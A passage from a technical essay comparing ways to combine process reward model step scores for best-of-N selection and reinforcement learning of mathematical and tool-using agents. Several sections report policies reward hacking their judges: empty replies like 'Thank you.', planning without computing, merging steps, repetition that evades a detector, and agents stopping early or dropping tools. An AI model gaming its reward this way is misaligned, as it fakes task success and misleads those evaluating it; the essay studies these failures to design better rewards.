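| A | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.795 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The choice moves directly from C to B. Power means do the same, switching at about $p = -2.7$. A has both the worst single step and a lower average than C, and no compromise between the two rules selects it.

These rules are still useful in more ordinary cases. Unlike the minimum, a soft minimum uses every step, so it can separate two runs whose worst steps are equally bad. A single false alarm also lowers it less. In the 20-step run above, one step at 0.2 lowers the soft minimum with $\beta = 5$ from 0.95 to 0.73, compared with 0.91 for the mean and 0.20 for the minimum. In a 50-step run, the same step would lower it to 0.83, so longer runs still dilute mistakes, though more slowly than with the mean.

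For any negative $p$, a single zero makes the power mean zero, as in a product, but not the soft minimum. With $\beta = 10$, the soft minimum of one zero and nineteen scores of 0.95 is 0.30, which could still beat a trajectory of mediocre but harmless steps. Leaving out the factor $1/T$ in the soft minimum is also an easy mistake. It subtracts $(\log T)/\beta$ from the score and so penalizes length again.

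### Best-of-N results in mathematics

The earliest evidence suggests that the choice between minimum and product hardly matters for mathematics. Lightman and colleagues tried both when picking one solution from 1,860 for each of 500 test problems. They also had to decide how to treat "neutral" steps, such as those that are valid but make no progress.

| Treatment of neutral steps | Product | Minimum |
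|---|---|---|
| Counted as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counted as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst settings differ by four problems out of 500. The team chose the product but noted that it is slightly biased against longer solutions.

The treatment of neutral steps could matter far more for agents. C's nine lookups are neutral in this sense because they are valid but achieve nothing. If the judge scored them 0.1 instead of 0.85, C would come last under every rule in the first table. A scoring guide that marks down useless steps can therefore counter padding more effectively than changing the aggregation rule, provided the judge can tell a useless lookup from a cautious one.

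*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made a wider comparison of seven rules: the minimum, maximum, product, mean and last score, plus two averages based on odds. It trained judges on easier competition problems and tested them on the full range of difficulty. The minimum worked well for best-of-N, and the product for weighted voting, in which each solution votes for its final answer with a weight equal to its score.

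In one of their examples, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer, and the question is how far it goes in 90 seconds. Of the sampled solutions, 139 answered 36 meters and 99 answered 10 meters, which is correct. A plain majority vote would choose 36 meters, but the weighted vote chose 10 meters because the scores for that answer added up to 23.7, compared with 11.3 for 36 meters. The product may suit voting because it pushes the scores of doubtful solutions close to zero, so even a large number of them carry little weight. One solution with the wrong answer scored 0.00007, while one with the right answer scored 0.74.

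Voting requires answers that can match, which mathematics problems have but many agent tasks don't. It could count runs that leave a database in the same final state as giving the same answer, but two different reports have no obvious answer in common.

Sun and colleagues found that the last score did poorly with judges trained on human labels of step correctness, and much better with judges trained on labels from rollouts. This fits the theory, since rollout labels measure value. The last score also worked better with judges trained on a mix of step labels and final-answer labels.

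The same study gives a reason not to trust a judge of whole runs just because it judges steps well. A judge trained only on steps classified 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of whole solutions. A judge trained on final answers classified 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of whole solutions correctly. Training on both gave 79.8% and 74.4%, so adding final answers to the step training improved accuracy on whole solutions and barely reduced accuracy on steps.

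Changing the judge can also have a larger effect than switching between minimum and product. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, ran best-of-32 on competition mathematics with solutions from five models. With one judge, it averaged 52.7%, worse than the 57.1% from a majority vote that ignored the judge. With another judge scoring the same solutions, it averaged 61.8%. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, so it tends to select runs that the judge overrates. When the judge is weak, a sensible rule for combining step scores can't prevent this.

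Even a good judge may have only modest room to improve on a majority vote. In *SCAN*'s best-of-8 comparison on four mathematics test sets, a majority vote averaged 68.7%, several existing judges scored between 68.7% and 70.1%, and a perfect selector would have reached 75.7%.

### Making the product a real probability

The product has the clearest justification of all the fixed rules, but it needs step scores that multiply to the probability of success. Ordinary judges usually learn to classify each step separately, which doesn't ensure that their scores will do this. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge so that its scores do, using a method called conditional reward modeling.

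The judge estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ puts the solution into a state from which it can't reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. The trajectory score is the probability that this never happens:

$$S(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

Training raises $S(\tau)$ for solutions with a correct final answer. For failed solutions, it lowers $S(\tau)$ and also teaches the judge to place the fatal step where the label puts it. The reward for a single step is $r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$, and these rewards add up to $\log S(\tau)$. This formula comes from potential-based reward shaping, a method that adds to each step's reward the change in some measure of promise, without changing which behavior is best overall. Here the measure is the logarithm of the chance that the solution is still on track.

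This definition changes the refund example. The agent can recover from A's wrong lookup, so $h_t$ should be small there. Suppose A's five values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. The product is then 0.94. C's lookups might each have an $h_t$ of 0.01, but stopping without a refund is fatal, and a value of 0.95 there lowers C's product to about 0.05. B scores equally low because it hands over the case unfinished. The rule that ranked B first in the first table now ranks A first, because the step scores measure irreversible failure instead of correctness.

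Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested the judge on a 3-billion-parameter model's solutions to 500 competition problems. They trained all the judges on the same data.

| Judge | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Best of 32 | Best of 64 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 53.0% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 55.8% | 56.6% |
| Ordinary PRM | 54.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Trained on outcomes only | 51.6% | 51.4% | 51.8% | 49.0% | 49.2% |

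The conditional judge was worse with 8 candidates and better from 16 on. At 32 candidates, it led the ordinary PRM by seven problems. On a second set of grade-school problems, a judge trained to rank neighboring steps beat the conditional judge up to 32 candidates and lost at 64 and 128. So the gains are small, and they reflect a different training method as well as a different rule.

The advantage was larger in beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions as the model writes. With a sampling budget of 100, the conditional judge reached 63.0% and the next best reached 58.8%. Scores that mean the same thing at every step probably help here, because partial solutions differ in how much work remains.

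Retraining alone would not be enough to apply this method to agents, because the method assumes that the model's output fully determines the next state. That is true of a written solution but not of a call to a live service, which may time out.

### Other subjects and longer solutions

The choice of rule seems to matter more in tests outside mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law, history and biology. Of the minimum, mean and last score, the minimum did best for both best-of-N and weighted voting. With 16 solutions per question, voting weighted by the minimum was right 61.2% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a plain majority.

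The judge's training may explain part of this result. Zeng and colleagues discarded every step after the first error, so the judge was not trained to score what follows a mistake. The minimum needs only one low score at the error, while the mean and the last score rely on later steps, where the judge's scores are unreliable. The result is therefore good evidence for using the minimum with judges trained only on steps up to the first error, but weaker evidence that the minimum is the best rule in general.

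*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) presents the most direct challenge to combining step scores at all. It compares step judges with outcome judges, which give a single verdict on the whole solution. It tests two versions of each, one that outputs a score directly and one that first writes out its checks. In mathematics, the direct step judge beat the direct outcome judge. Across the 14 subjects, the two direct judges were about equal, and the outcome judge that writes out its checks was the best overall.

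Their explanation is that errors in step scores accumulate with length. Let $u_t$ be the true conditional probability that step $t$ is correct, and $\hat{u}_t$ the judge's estimate. Under the product rule, the error in the logarithm of the trajectory score is the sum of the errors at each step:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t\right)$$

If each step's error has a variance of at least $\sigma^2$, and errors at different steps cancel only to a limited degree, measured by $\gamma$, then

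$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T$$

For example, if the errors are independent and the logarithm of each score is typically off by 0.1, the product is typically off by a factor of 1.25 after five steps and a factor of 2 after fifty.

The proof is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the comparison suggests. The matching bound for outcome judges doesn't grow with length because the proof assumes that these judges' noise doesn't. A judge that has to read a whole 100-step run at once may well become less reliable too. The theorem applies to the product, whereas the experiments used the minimum to combine the direct judge's step scores. And an error that affects all the candidates equally doesn't change their ranking.

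The measurements are also mixed. Compared with the outcome judges, both step judges got worse at classifying solutions as the number of steps grew. But across the 14 subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was −0.06 for the direct step judge and −0.61 for the step judge that writes out its checks. The second judge had another disadvantage, because filtering had removed many long solutions from its training data.

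The study's findings on recovery from mistakes are the most relevant to agents. In a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15.3% contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer. Step judges did particularly badly on these, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones, whereas outcome judges improved with size. Lee and colleagues suspect that larger step judges learn more thoroughly to treat everything after an error as wrong. To check that the outcome judges weren't just recognizing correct answers, the team replaced the working with steps from other solutions, and the judges' accuracy fell sharply. They recommend outcome judges for long solutions and where recoveries are common, which is the case in most agent tasks.

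All of these comparisons use written reasoning, and none involves an agent calling tools. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude tool use. The difference in length alone makes it risky to apply the results to tool-using agents. The solutions in Zeng and colleagues' training data averaged about six labeled steps, counting up to the first error. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, a judge would wrongly flag about a quarter of faultless six-step solutions, and the minimum can still work well at that rate. At fifty steps, the judge would wrongly flag 92% of faultless solutions.

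## Training on the worst step

Best-of-N only chooses among finished runs, but training changes the policy in response to the judge's scores, so the policy tends to find whatever the judge overrates. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to the fact that reinforcement learning normally adds up the step rewards, whereas best-of-N usually scores a solution by its worst step. The paper's method, PURE (process-supervised reinforcement learning), uses the worst step in training too.

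### How PURE works

PURE looks for the policy with the highest expected minimum:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\min(s_1, \ldots, s_T)\right]$$

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say in a blog post on the method that they rejected the product of the step scores because it doesn't work with negative scores and shrinks toward zero in long solutions.

Training also needs a return for every step. If $w$ is the worst step, the return is

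$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(s_t, \ldots, s_T) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one therefore has the worst score as its return, on the reasoning that earlier steps led to the worst step and later ones can't change the minimum.

Ordinary training code computes a return by adding up rewards. PURE leaves that code alone and transforms the rewards that go into it, using a temperature $\kappa$:

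$$s_t^{*} = \frac{e^{-s_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{-s_j/\kappa}} \; s_t$$

The fraction is a softmax weight. The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. As the temperature $\kappa$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and all the others drop to zero, so the rewards from step $t$ onward add up to $G_t$. When $\kappa$ is very large, the weights are equal and the rewards add up to the mean score.

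For trajectory A at a temperature of 0.1, the wrong lookup gets 99.6% of the weight:

| Step of A | Score | Transformed reward | Return | Return if every score is 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the refund policy | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.203 | −0.297 |
| Looks up the wrong customer | 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.202 | −0.298 |
| Finds the right account | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Issues the refund | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
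| Tells the customer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The step that finds the right account gets about an eightieth of the return of the mistake it corrects. At a temperature of 1, the wrong lookup would have only 33% of the weight, and A's total would be 0.67, closer to A's mean of 0.76 than to its minimum of 0.2.

### Why the scores need a sign

With scores between 0 and 1, every return is positive, so training on them directly would reinforce the wrong lookup, and more strongly than the correction. Subtracting 0.5 from every score gives the wrong lookup a negative return without changing the weights, as the last column shows. But it also gives a negative return to reading the refund policy, which was a sensible first step. Cheng and colleagues' own judge gives bad steps negative scores.

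Subtracting a baseline from the returns also discourages the wrong lookup, but it has a side effect. Suppose the baseline for A is the average return of the steps in the other two refund runs, which is 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C. The wrong lookup then gets an advantage of −0.15, while finding the account and issuing the refund get −0.35 each. Training would discourage the repair more than the mistake. (PURE's baseline averages over tokens and divides by the maximum response length, so it is much closer to zero for short answers.)

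Positive scores cause another problem that no constant baseline can fix. Under PURE's formula, an agent that makes no further mistakes after the wrong lookup has a return of about 0 for its next step. If it instead makes an even worse mistake, scored 0.1, its return is 0.1, so the second mistake gets the higher return. Subtracting 0.5 from the scores changes the worse mistake's return to −0.4, which at least has the right sign.

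There is also an exact way to train on a minimum. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, reward each step with the change it makes to the minimum so far. The first step's reward is its own score. After that,

$$r_t = \min(0,\; s_t - m_{t-1})$$

where $m_{t-1}$ is the lowest score before step $t$. For A the rewards are 0.9, −0.7, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to the minimum of 0.2. The wrong lookup's return is −0.7 wherever the scale's zero lies. The policy also needs to know $m_{t-1}$, because the best action can depend on how badly the run has already gone. A language model can see its earlier steps but not normally the judge's scores for them. Nägele and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as limiting a simulated spacecraft's top speed, not on language models.

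Even in this exact version, the correction gets zero. PURE's neglect of recovery therefore comes from the minimum itself, not from the softmax approximation.

### Results in mathematics

Cheng and colleagues trained their judge on PRM800K, the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition-style problems, sampling eight solutions per problem. One version used only the judge's scores, another used only verified answers (an outcome reward), and a third used the judge throughout and added verified answers for a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

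| Base model | Before training | Verified answers only | PRM only | PRM plus a tenth verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on the minimum matched training on verified answers, and the runs with a judge needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. The mixture did best every time. But its 53.3 average depends heavily on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The mixture scored 82.5% there, while the other two versions scored 60%. On the other four tests, the mixture averaged 46.0 and the other two versions of that model averaged 45.4 and 45.3. The gains for the other two models are smaller but more evenly spread across the tests. All these scores come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so they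 don't show any later collapse.

When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed by training step 25, with or without some verified answers. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, well below the untrained model's. Training on the minimum step score stayed stable for more than 200 steps. With the process reward model (PRM) alone, reward hacking began at about step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. With some verified answers added, training stayed stable for 500 steps.

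A few verified answers don't always prevent collapse, though. In another run with the mixture, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the judge's scores, and training collapsed at step 365. The collapse took only five updates. The policy had begun producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in correct answers, so the answer checker rewarded them. Marking the repetitive solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

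A temperature of 0.1 gave the best average of the three settings tested, at 45.6, while 0.01 and 1 both averaged 42.8. This is weak evidence. The comparison supposedly used the mixture, but its scores for 0.1 match the PRM-only scores for the same model on all five tests, so one of the two sets of scores is probably mislabeled.

The collapse of the summed version is also weaker evidence against sums than it looks, because its returns are larger than PURE's, and larger returns can destabilize training by themselves. In Cheng and colleagues' worked example, the summed returns reach 2.54, while PURE's never exceed 0.32 in absolute value. Zhang and colleagues, who built the conditional judge described in the previous section, add up rewards that are never positive. With the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and no verified answers, their method beat PURE on five of six tests, scoring 40.0%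 to PURE's 30.8% on one of them. The two methods also used different judges, but the result suggests that a sum can work if extra steps can't add to the reward.

### Three ways to hack the judge

In one of the three hacks Cheng and colleagues describe, the model thinks about a problem without solving it. In their example, three planning steps that the judge rated highly are followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. With summed rewards, the planning steps have returns between 0.82 and 2.54 and all six solution steps have negative returns, so the model learns to plan and not to calculate. Asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, one such model wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never computed a number. In the nine-step example, PURE makes every step less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong one.

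Another hack is to write the whole solution as one step. The judge treats a double line break as the end of a step. An early version of the baseline subtracted an average reward at every step, which penalized solutions with more steps, so the model stopped writing double line breaks. The fix was to average over tokens instead.

The most common hack with the PRM alone was an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The judge reads from left to right, so its score for such a step can't reflect that nothing follows. Using the minimum step score encourages this hack, because a policy that has found one harmless step with a high score can't raise the minimum by adding another.

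Later work confirms that training against a PRM can be fragile. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reran PURE's code on the same three base models, using a judge trained on the same human labels but built on a different model. All three policies eventually hacked the judge, even with verified answers for a tenth of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so within 50 training steps. The PRM-only runs also used twice the original learning rate, so this isn't an exact replication, but it shows that PURE's stability depends heavily on the judge and the settings.

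The same experiments included a judge trained on another language model's assessments instead of correctness labels. With this judge, both mathematics models finished training without signs of hacking, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions of $|2n-7|=3$, it split the equation into its two cases and stopped, and the judge scored this response 0.99.

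### Short, cautious agents

An agent could do much the same by making one careful lookup and stopping. But some of the hacks should be easier to prevent in tool-using agents. The program around the agent decides where a step ends, so the agent can't merge steps by leaving out line breaks, although it can still pack many operations into one script. A judge that reads the finished run can also identify the last step and mark down the decision to stop there, as it did with C.

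The preference for short, cautious runs is harder to remove. If GRPO used the minimum scores of A, B and C (0.2, 0.6 and 0.3) as trajectory rewards, their advantages would be −0.98, +1.37 and −0.39. Training would teach the agent to ask a question, read the policy and hand the case to a colleague. False alarms in long runs further encourage the agent to finish early.

Training on the worst step also fails to reward recovery. Once A has opened the wrong account, its minimum can't rise above 0.2. It scores 0.2 whether the agent then finds the right account and issues the refund or gives up, unless the judge rates giving up even lower. This matters less in mathematics, where solutions seldom recover from an error, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) even defines correctness so that no later step can undo one.

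The evidence on tool-using agents is very thin. A search of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no experiment that trained one on PURE's minimum. The nearest comparison involves image editing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MT-EditFlow*, trained models to carry out three editing instructions in a row, with another model judging each edit. They tried three rewards:

- 1 if all three edits succeeded and 0 otherwise, which is the minimum of three pass-or-fail scores
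- the average of the pass-or-fail scores
- the average of scores from 1 to 5

The average of the graded scores worked best and the all-or-nothing reward worst. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of successful examples. If each edit succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed 73% of the time, but all fifty steps of a longer run would succeed only 0.5% of the time. They didn't test the minimum of the graded scores, which would be closer to PURE and would still distinguish between failed runs. So the experiment is evidence against an all-or-nothing reward, but only weak evidence about a graded minimum.

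Some other rewards do include an all-or-nothing condition as one part. *ToolVision* (2026) trains a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. It adds a bonus of up to 0.5 only if the answer is correct, the model used a tool and no tool call failed. A run that recovers from a failed call loses the bonus but still gets the reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the model still has an incentive to recover.

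*SEAgent* (2025), which trains agents to operate a computer, focuses on the first error instead of the worst step. In a failed run, it rewards the steps before the first error and penalizes the error itself, whereas PURE would discourage those earlier steps too. In a successful run, it rewards every step until the agent starts doing something redundant. If the judge calls the wrong lookup in A redundant, SEAgent rewards only the step that reads the policy, and the refund gets no reward. Otherwise, it rewards all five steps, including the wrong lookup.

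### Giving credit for recovery

One remedy is to rescore an error after the agent repairs it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of tool-using agents, labels a step +1 if it identifies and corrects an earlier error, and −1 if it depends on an error the agent has not yet corrected. This credits the correction, but the original error keeps its −1 and still sets the minimum. To change the minimum, the judge would have to raise the error's own score. If the score for A's wrong lookup rose from 0.2 to 0.7 after the correction, A's minimum would be 0.7 and A would rank first.

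The judge would also need to recognize repairs. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model check whether a later step explicitly corrects an earlier one. Its purpose is nearly the opposite, to stop a successful repair from making the original step look correct, but the same check could trigger rescoring.

Rescoring fixes the ranking, but PURE still gives the wrong lookup more credit than the correction. With the new score, and 0.5 subtracted from every score as before, the wrong lookup has a return of +0.24 and the correction only +0.11. Rewarding each step by the change it makes to the score so far works better here. A's score drops from 0.9 to 0.2 at the mistake, then rises to 0.7 at the correction and stays there, so the correction gets +0.5. The wrong lookup has a return of −0.2, which is its own −0.7 plus the correction's +0.5. As long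 as a repaired error scores lower than a clean step, the agent gains nothing by making mistakes in order to fix them.

Another remedy is to score longer segments. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats everything an agent does between two customer messages as one unit, and adds credit based on how the customer reacts. If A's two lookups and the refund all fall between two messages, a judge could score them together. The minimum would then be taken over segments, so a quickly repaired detour would have little effect on the score, while an unrepaired mistake would still lower it. However, credit within a segment becomes less precise. In a task with only one customer message, the whole run is one segment, and the method no longer separates good steps from bad ones.

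For some tasks, it makes sense to reverse PURE and credit a step with the best score that follows it. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to improve code for graphics processors over several turns. Giving each turn only its own score failed to reward weak early drafts that led to fast code later. With few turns, the maximum of later scores, discounted by distance, worked better than their sum, but a sum scaled best over eight turns. With a discount of 0.8 per step, A's wrong lookup would get 0.72. This is reasonable for drafts, where only the best version matters, but an agent can't undo a payment to the wrong customer by making a correct one later.

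A reward can also leave individual mistakes unpenalized. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to recover from failures, a completed task earns the full reward of 1.0 if the run has no more than 12 steps. Each further step lowers the reward by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.3, and repeating the same call four times reduces it to zero. A would earn 1.0, since a single failed call doesn't lower the reward by itself.

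Agents may need practice at recovery as well as a reward for it, because training has few repairs to reinforce if the policy seldom makes any. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) deliberately creates failed tool calls, for example by removing an argument, and trains the model to diagnose and repair them. This improved both error repair and accuracy on a standard test of multi-turn tool calls. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) uses a second model to write the error message that a wrong call would have triggered. In one of its examples, an agent trained with ordinary GRPO lost track of the state of its files and began making things up, while the agent trained on recovery ran a search command to find out where it was.

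## Training on sums and averages

Unlike the minimum, a sum or an average gives credit for recovering from a mistake, because every later step counts, but filler steps count too. If GRPO used the summed step scores of the three refund runs as rewards (3.8 for A, 1.8 for B and 7.95 for C), the advantages would be −0.28, −1.06 and +1.34. Training would encourage C's pointless lookups and make every action in A less likely, including the refund. With the mean, the advantages are +0.49, −1.39 and +0.90, so training would make A's actions more likely, but C's advantage is still almost twice A's.

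### What one more step is worth

Suppose an agent has taken $T$ steps with a mean score of $m$, and it can either stop or take one more step with score $s$. The extra step changes the reward by

$$\Delta_{\text{sum}} = s, \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{s - m}{T+1}$$

Summing step scores rewards every step with a positive score, however little it helps with the task. If scores range from 0 to 1, nearly every step has a positive score, so the agent does best by continuing until the turn limit. The summed version of PURE collapsed early in training, and Cheng and colleagues report that collapsed models often repeat themselves until they hit the maximum length.

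Negative scores reverse the incentive. If every available step scores below zero, the agent gets the highest sum by stopping at once, even when it could still finish the task. A sum does at least favor taking a step scored −0.3 if it makes a step scored +0.5 possible.

If the reward is the mean step score, a step raises it only by scoring above the run's current average. After a bad start that average is low, so filler steps can raise it. A's mean after the wrong lookup is 0.55, and ten harmless lookups at 0.85 would raise it to 0.80 without repairing anything. After a good start, a hard step can lower the mean even when the task requires it. Suppose an agent has taken four steps at 0.95 and only the refund remains, but the case is ambiguous and the judge would give the refund 0.7. Issuing the refund lowers the mean to 0.90, while stopping keeps it at 0.95 unless the judge marks down the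 decision to stop.

In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, an early, small study, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) compared rules for combining step scores into a training reward. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and gave it one reward at the end of each solution, equal to the average, product, maximum or minimum of the step scores. On grade-school problems, the maximum did best, with a relative gain of 33%, while the average and the minimum lowered accuracy. On competition problems, all four rules lowered accuracy, and a reward model that judged the whole solution at once did best.

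The maximum's success is weak evidence that it is a good rule. Pan and colleagues capped rewards at 0.7, so under the maximum, any solution with one step above that level received the same reward as a perfect one, and the model may often have had nothing to learn from. Batch sizes and learning rates also differed between the rules. The experiment does show that the choice of rule can decide whether training helps or hurts, at least for a small model with a small judge.

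### Recall and precision

Many rewards for tool use count completed subtasks instead of adding up a judge's scores, but they create the same incentives. Suppose a task has $n$ required subtasks and the agent solves $k$ of them with $c$ tool calls. If each call scores 1 when it solves a new subtask and 0 otherwise, the scores have sum $k$ and mean $k/c$. Recall, the share of required subtasks solved, is $k/n$, the sum divided by a constant. Precision, the number of subtasks solved per call, is the mean.

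The harmonic mean of the two, F1, simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{k}{c} \cdot \frac{k}{n}}{\frac{k}{c} + \frac{k}{n}} = \frac{2k}{n + c}$$

Let $q$ be the chance that one more call solves a new subtask. The next table shows when that call raises the expected reward.

| Reward | Formula | The call pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | $k/n$ | $q > 0$ |
| Precision | $k/c$ | $q > k/c$ |
| F1 | $2k/(n+c)$ | $q > k/(n+c)$, which is half the current F1 |

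Recall doesn't penalize useless calls, so the agent may as well try everything. Under precision, an agent that solves one of five subtasks with its first call already has a perfect score, which no uncertain call can improve. Under F1, another call raises the expected score if its probability of solving a subtask exceeds a threshold that is never above one half.

In *ASTRA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all three rewards. They trained tool-using agents with GRPO in simulated environments where a program can check each subtask, and changed only the reward between runs. With recall alone, the number of turns grew rapidly, and the longer sequences destabilized training until it collapsed. With precision alone, the agent made fewer and fewer calls, and training collapsed later on. With F1, both the number of turns and training stayed stable.

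On a benchmark of multi-turn function calling, the final 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 48.5% before reinforcement learning to 58.1% after it. The number of steps per subtask barely changed, from 3.1 to 3.2, so the improvement did not come simply from taking more steps.

The precision term is useful only if the agent has wrong tools to choose from. Tian and colleagues added irrelevant tools to each training task, some similar to the right ones and some obviously unrelated. Leaving these tools out gave the worst results of the settings they tried, because the agent never had to reject a plausible but wrong tool.

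They also use simple averages to grade the example trajectories for an earlier, supervised stage of training. One is the share of tool calls that succeed. Their tool emulator makes 20% of calls fail at random, so some runs score lower through bad luck. Another is the share of calls that are necessary, which is similar to precision. Unnecessary calls score 0 in this average, so adding them can't dilute a mistake.

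F1 has its own weakness, because it can fall when an agent solves a subtask that takes several calls. Solving one more subtask with $j$ calls raises F1 only if $j < 2/F_1$, where $F_1$ is the score before those calls. Suppose an agent has solved three of four subtasks with three calls, for an F1 of 0.857. Solving the last subtask raises F1 to 0.889 if it takes two calls, but lowers it to 0.80 if it takes three. This matters little in *ASTRA*, which gives each subtask a tool that can return the answer directly. Where subtasks often take several calls, an agent trained on F1 could learn to leave the hardest ones unsolved.

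Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, give the clearest figures on what happens without a precision term. Their agent answers chemistry questions by chaining calls to specialized tools, such as a compound lookup and a molecular weight calculator. Each question comes with a reference chain of two to six calls. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with no supervised warm-up, so the reward was the only training signal. One version rewarded recall of the reference calls, matched on name and arguments, and another rewarded F1 on the same calls.

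| | Recall only | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question (reference: 3.15) | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Calls that repeat a tool already used | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Runs that never give an answer | 97% | 0% |
| Recall of the reference tools | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 19.7% | 94.3% |

Two other F1 rewards had much the same effect on behavior. The recall-trained agent's repeated calls make sense as guesses, because calling a tool again with different arguments is another chance to match the reference. F1 fixed the failure to answer even though neither reward in the table checks the final answer. A run ends when the agent either answers or reaches its limit. Recall gives the agent no reason to answer, since extra calls don't lower the reward and answering doesn't raise it. Because F1 falls with each surplus call, the agent has a reason to stop calling tools, and it can do that by answering.

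An agent can also still get a high F1 after a failed call if it recovers. In one of Dariani and colleagues' training runs, the agent had to convert a compound's identifier to a structural formula and then compute two properties from it. It mistyped an argument name, read the error message and repeated the call correctly. It made four calls where the reference had three, which gives an F1 of 0.857. Stopping at the error would have given 0. The agent can't have learned to correct errors by copying the reference chains, since they contain only successful calls.

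The precision term may still leave an agent too cautious. When Dariani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on F1 without a supervised warm-up, precision reached 93.1% but recall only 77.3%. When they first trained the model on the reference chains, recall reached 95.1%. Reinforcement learning can rarely reward the missing calls if the model seldom tries them.

### When the agent makes no calls

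An agent can also avoid the penalty for bad calls by making no calls, so the designer has to decide what reward to give in that case. The sum of no scores is 0, and the product is 1 by convention. The mean is 0 divided by 0, so the designer has to choose a value for it. A reward that starts at full marks and subtracts for each fault also gives full marks to an agent that does nothing.

*S1-VL* (2026), a model from the ScienceOne AI group, ran into this problem. It answers scientific questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. Its original reward was

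$$R = 0.5\, r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{tool}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $r_{\text{con}}$ measures whether the reasoning and the cropped image support that answer. The last term, $r_{\text{tool}}$, was meant to discourage redundant calls. It gave full marks for zero calls or one call and less for each call after that.

The model stopped using its tools altogether. Answers with no tool calls got full marks for consistency, so making a single call could not raise the score, and it added a check on whether the crop was right. Early in training, answering directly was therefore the safer way to get a high consistency score.

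The revised reward sets $r_{\text{tool}}$ to 0 for zero calls, reduces its weight to 0.1, and adds a bonus of 0.1 for using a tool at least once. One call now earns 0.2 more than none, and going from one call to the maximum of eight lowers the reward by only 0.1. After this change, the model no longer abandoned its tools. The revision also creates a milder incentive in the opposite direction, toward unnecessary calls, because a crop earns the same 0.2 on a question the model could have answered without it.

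The right score for making no tool calls depends on the task. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,122 training examples in which the agent should call no tool, for instance because none of the available tools can help. On these examples, the agent scores 1 if it makes no calls and 0 otherwise. On the other tasks, an agent that makes no calls completes none of the required steps and gets no credit for them. This is cleaner than a general bonus for using tools, but it requires knowing in advance which tasks need them.

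### Length penalties and call budgets

The simplest remedy for padding under a sum is to put a price on every step. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, do this when they use a judge of scientific tool use for best-of-N:

$$S(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t - \lambda T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (s_t - \lambda)$$

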